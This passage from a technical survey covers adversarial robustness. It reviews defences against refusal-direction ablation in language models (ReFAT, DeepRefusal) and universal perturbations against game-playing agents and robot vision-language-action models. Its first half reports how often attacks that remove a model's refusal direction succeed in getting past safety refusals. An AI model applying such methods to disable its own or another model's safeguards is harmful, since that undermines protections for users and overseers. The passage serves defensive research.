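| ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT is clearly best only against the attack it trains on, but it does about as well as the gradient-based methods against other attacks and uses much less compute. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.9 to 65.2.

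Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation. Their evidence is that directions from the last few layers did more damage than most of 99 random ones. This is a weak test, because random directions usually do far less damage than the worst one, as they did with image classifiers.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, the method removes this direction at layers and tokens chosen by independent random draws, so r is explicit and nothing is maximised. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of the attack that removes the refusal direction fell from 92.5% to 0.2%.

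Training against a perturbation made in advance failed for image classifiers, and one result here, on Llama-2-7B, shows the same weakness. Removing the original model's direction never succeeded against the defended model, but removing a direction recomputed on the defended model succeeded 36.9% of the time.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, but found this unstable. On Llama-3-8B, the resulting model still failed 75.8% of the time when they removed its refusal direction, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. The attacks and training details differ, so it is unclear whether updating the direction helps.

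Over-refusal, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy, also depends on the probability of removal. The model refused 20% of harmless prompts when that probability was 0, 28.5% when it was 0.5, and 49.5% when it was 1.

Changing the training data may also make refusals harder to remove. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a case study of a small model, Labunets (2026) linked the vulnerability to refusals that all begin the same way. More varied openings spread refusal over more directions, so removing a few did less damage. All these language-model results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters and may not carry over to much larger ones.

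### Agents that act over many steps

An agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a new observation that depends partly on what it did. Its policy, with parameters θ, chooses each action. If an attacker adds the same δ to every observation xₜ, the objective is

min over θ of max over δ of E[ −Σₜ rewardₜ ], with actions aₜ chosen from xₜ + δ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D supplies the task and starting state. R supplies the environment's random events and any randomness in the agent's choice of actions. The loss is the negative of the total reward.

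Later observations depend on both θ and δ, because a wrong action leads to situations that the agent wouldn't otherwise have met. An attacker who optimises δ on recorded observations therefore solves only an approximation of the problem. The share of wrong actions is also a poor predictor of the final result. If a perturbation causes an irreversible mistake in 1% of steps, the agent has only a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one. Mistakes that the agent can correct may barely affect the result.

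*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attacks agents that play Atari games. Universal perturbations have a speed advantage here because the attacker can prepare δ in advance and add it to each frame in about 0.03 milliseconds. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, perturbations of up to about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale reduced an agent's average score from 21 to between −19.8 and −21.

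They also tested two existing defences, neither of which trains on universal perturbations. The first regularises the policy against the worst change to each observation. In Pong, the agent with this defence kept its full score at a perturbation budget of 2.5, but its score fell to about −21 at a budget of 5. In Freeway, it still scored at least 29.4 at a budget of 5, compared with 30 without an attack.

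The second defence predicts each frame from earlier ones and acts on the prediction if the real frame looks suspicious. At a budget of 2.5 in Pong, it restored the full score against a single-step attack tailored to each observation, but universal perturbations kept the average score at or below 0.7. Since per-input attackers are at least as strong as universal ones, the single-step attack must be much weaker than the strongest per-input attack on this defence.

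### Training a robot's vision against a running patch

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a defence against a universal perturbation. They applied it to OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The perturbation is a patch that covers about 5% of the image.

Like universal adversarial training, the method keeps one patch across batches and takes one gradient step on it per batch, but it trains only the model's image encoder. Every 1,000 steps, it replaces the patch with random noise so that the encoder is trained on more varied patterns.

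The patch and the encoder again have different losses. The patch maximises the disturbance to the encoded image and to its match with the instruction. The encoder minimises the squared distance between its output and the original encoder's output for the clean image. Training uses recorded images, so neither loss includes the reward or the effect of early mistakes on later observations.

The table shows how often the simulated robot failed its task before and after this training. The last column gives the results for an older attack that directly targets the robot's actions.

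| Tasks | No patch | Patch method used in training | Older patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 17.9% | 100% → 39.4% | 98.9% → 65.4% |
| Object | 12.0% → 17.3% | 100% → 58.6% | 92.5% → 58.8% |
| Goal | 26.9% → 22.8% | 100% → 73.9% | 98.6% → 91.6% |
| Long | 48.1% → 49.0% | 100% → 91.2% | 99.6% → 97.4% |

Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 34.2 points against their own attack. However, the older attack is stronger, so an attacker would choose it, and it still causes failure 78% of the time on average. The long tasks improve least, as expected if errors accumulate. If the team reused patches made for the original encoder, new patches could cause even more failures.

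Most other work on agents concerns attacks. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) optimises one patch of limited area over time steps and random placements. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) wraps its pattern round a sphere in the robot's workspace and evaluates it over the whole trajectory, including whether the task fails.

The budget can also include rules about which inputs are possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attack a network intrusion detector whose inputs are measurements that depend on one another. For example, the average packet size must equal the total size divided by the number of packets. A perturbation that changes one measurement must change the others to match, so a defender who trained against arbitrary changes within a norm limit would be training partly on traffic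 that can't exist.
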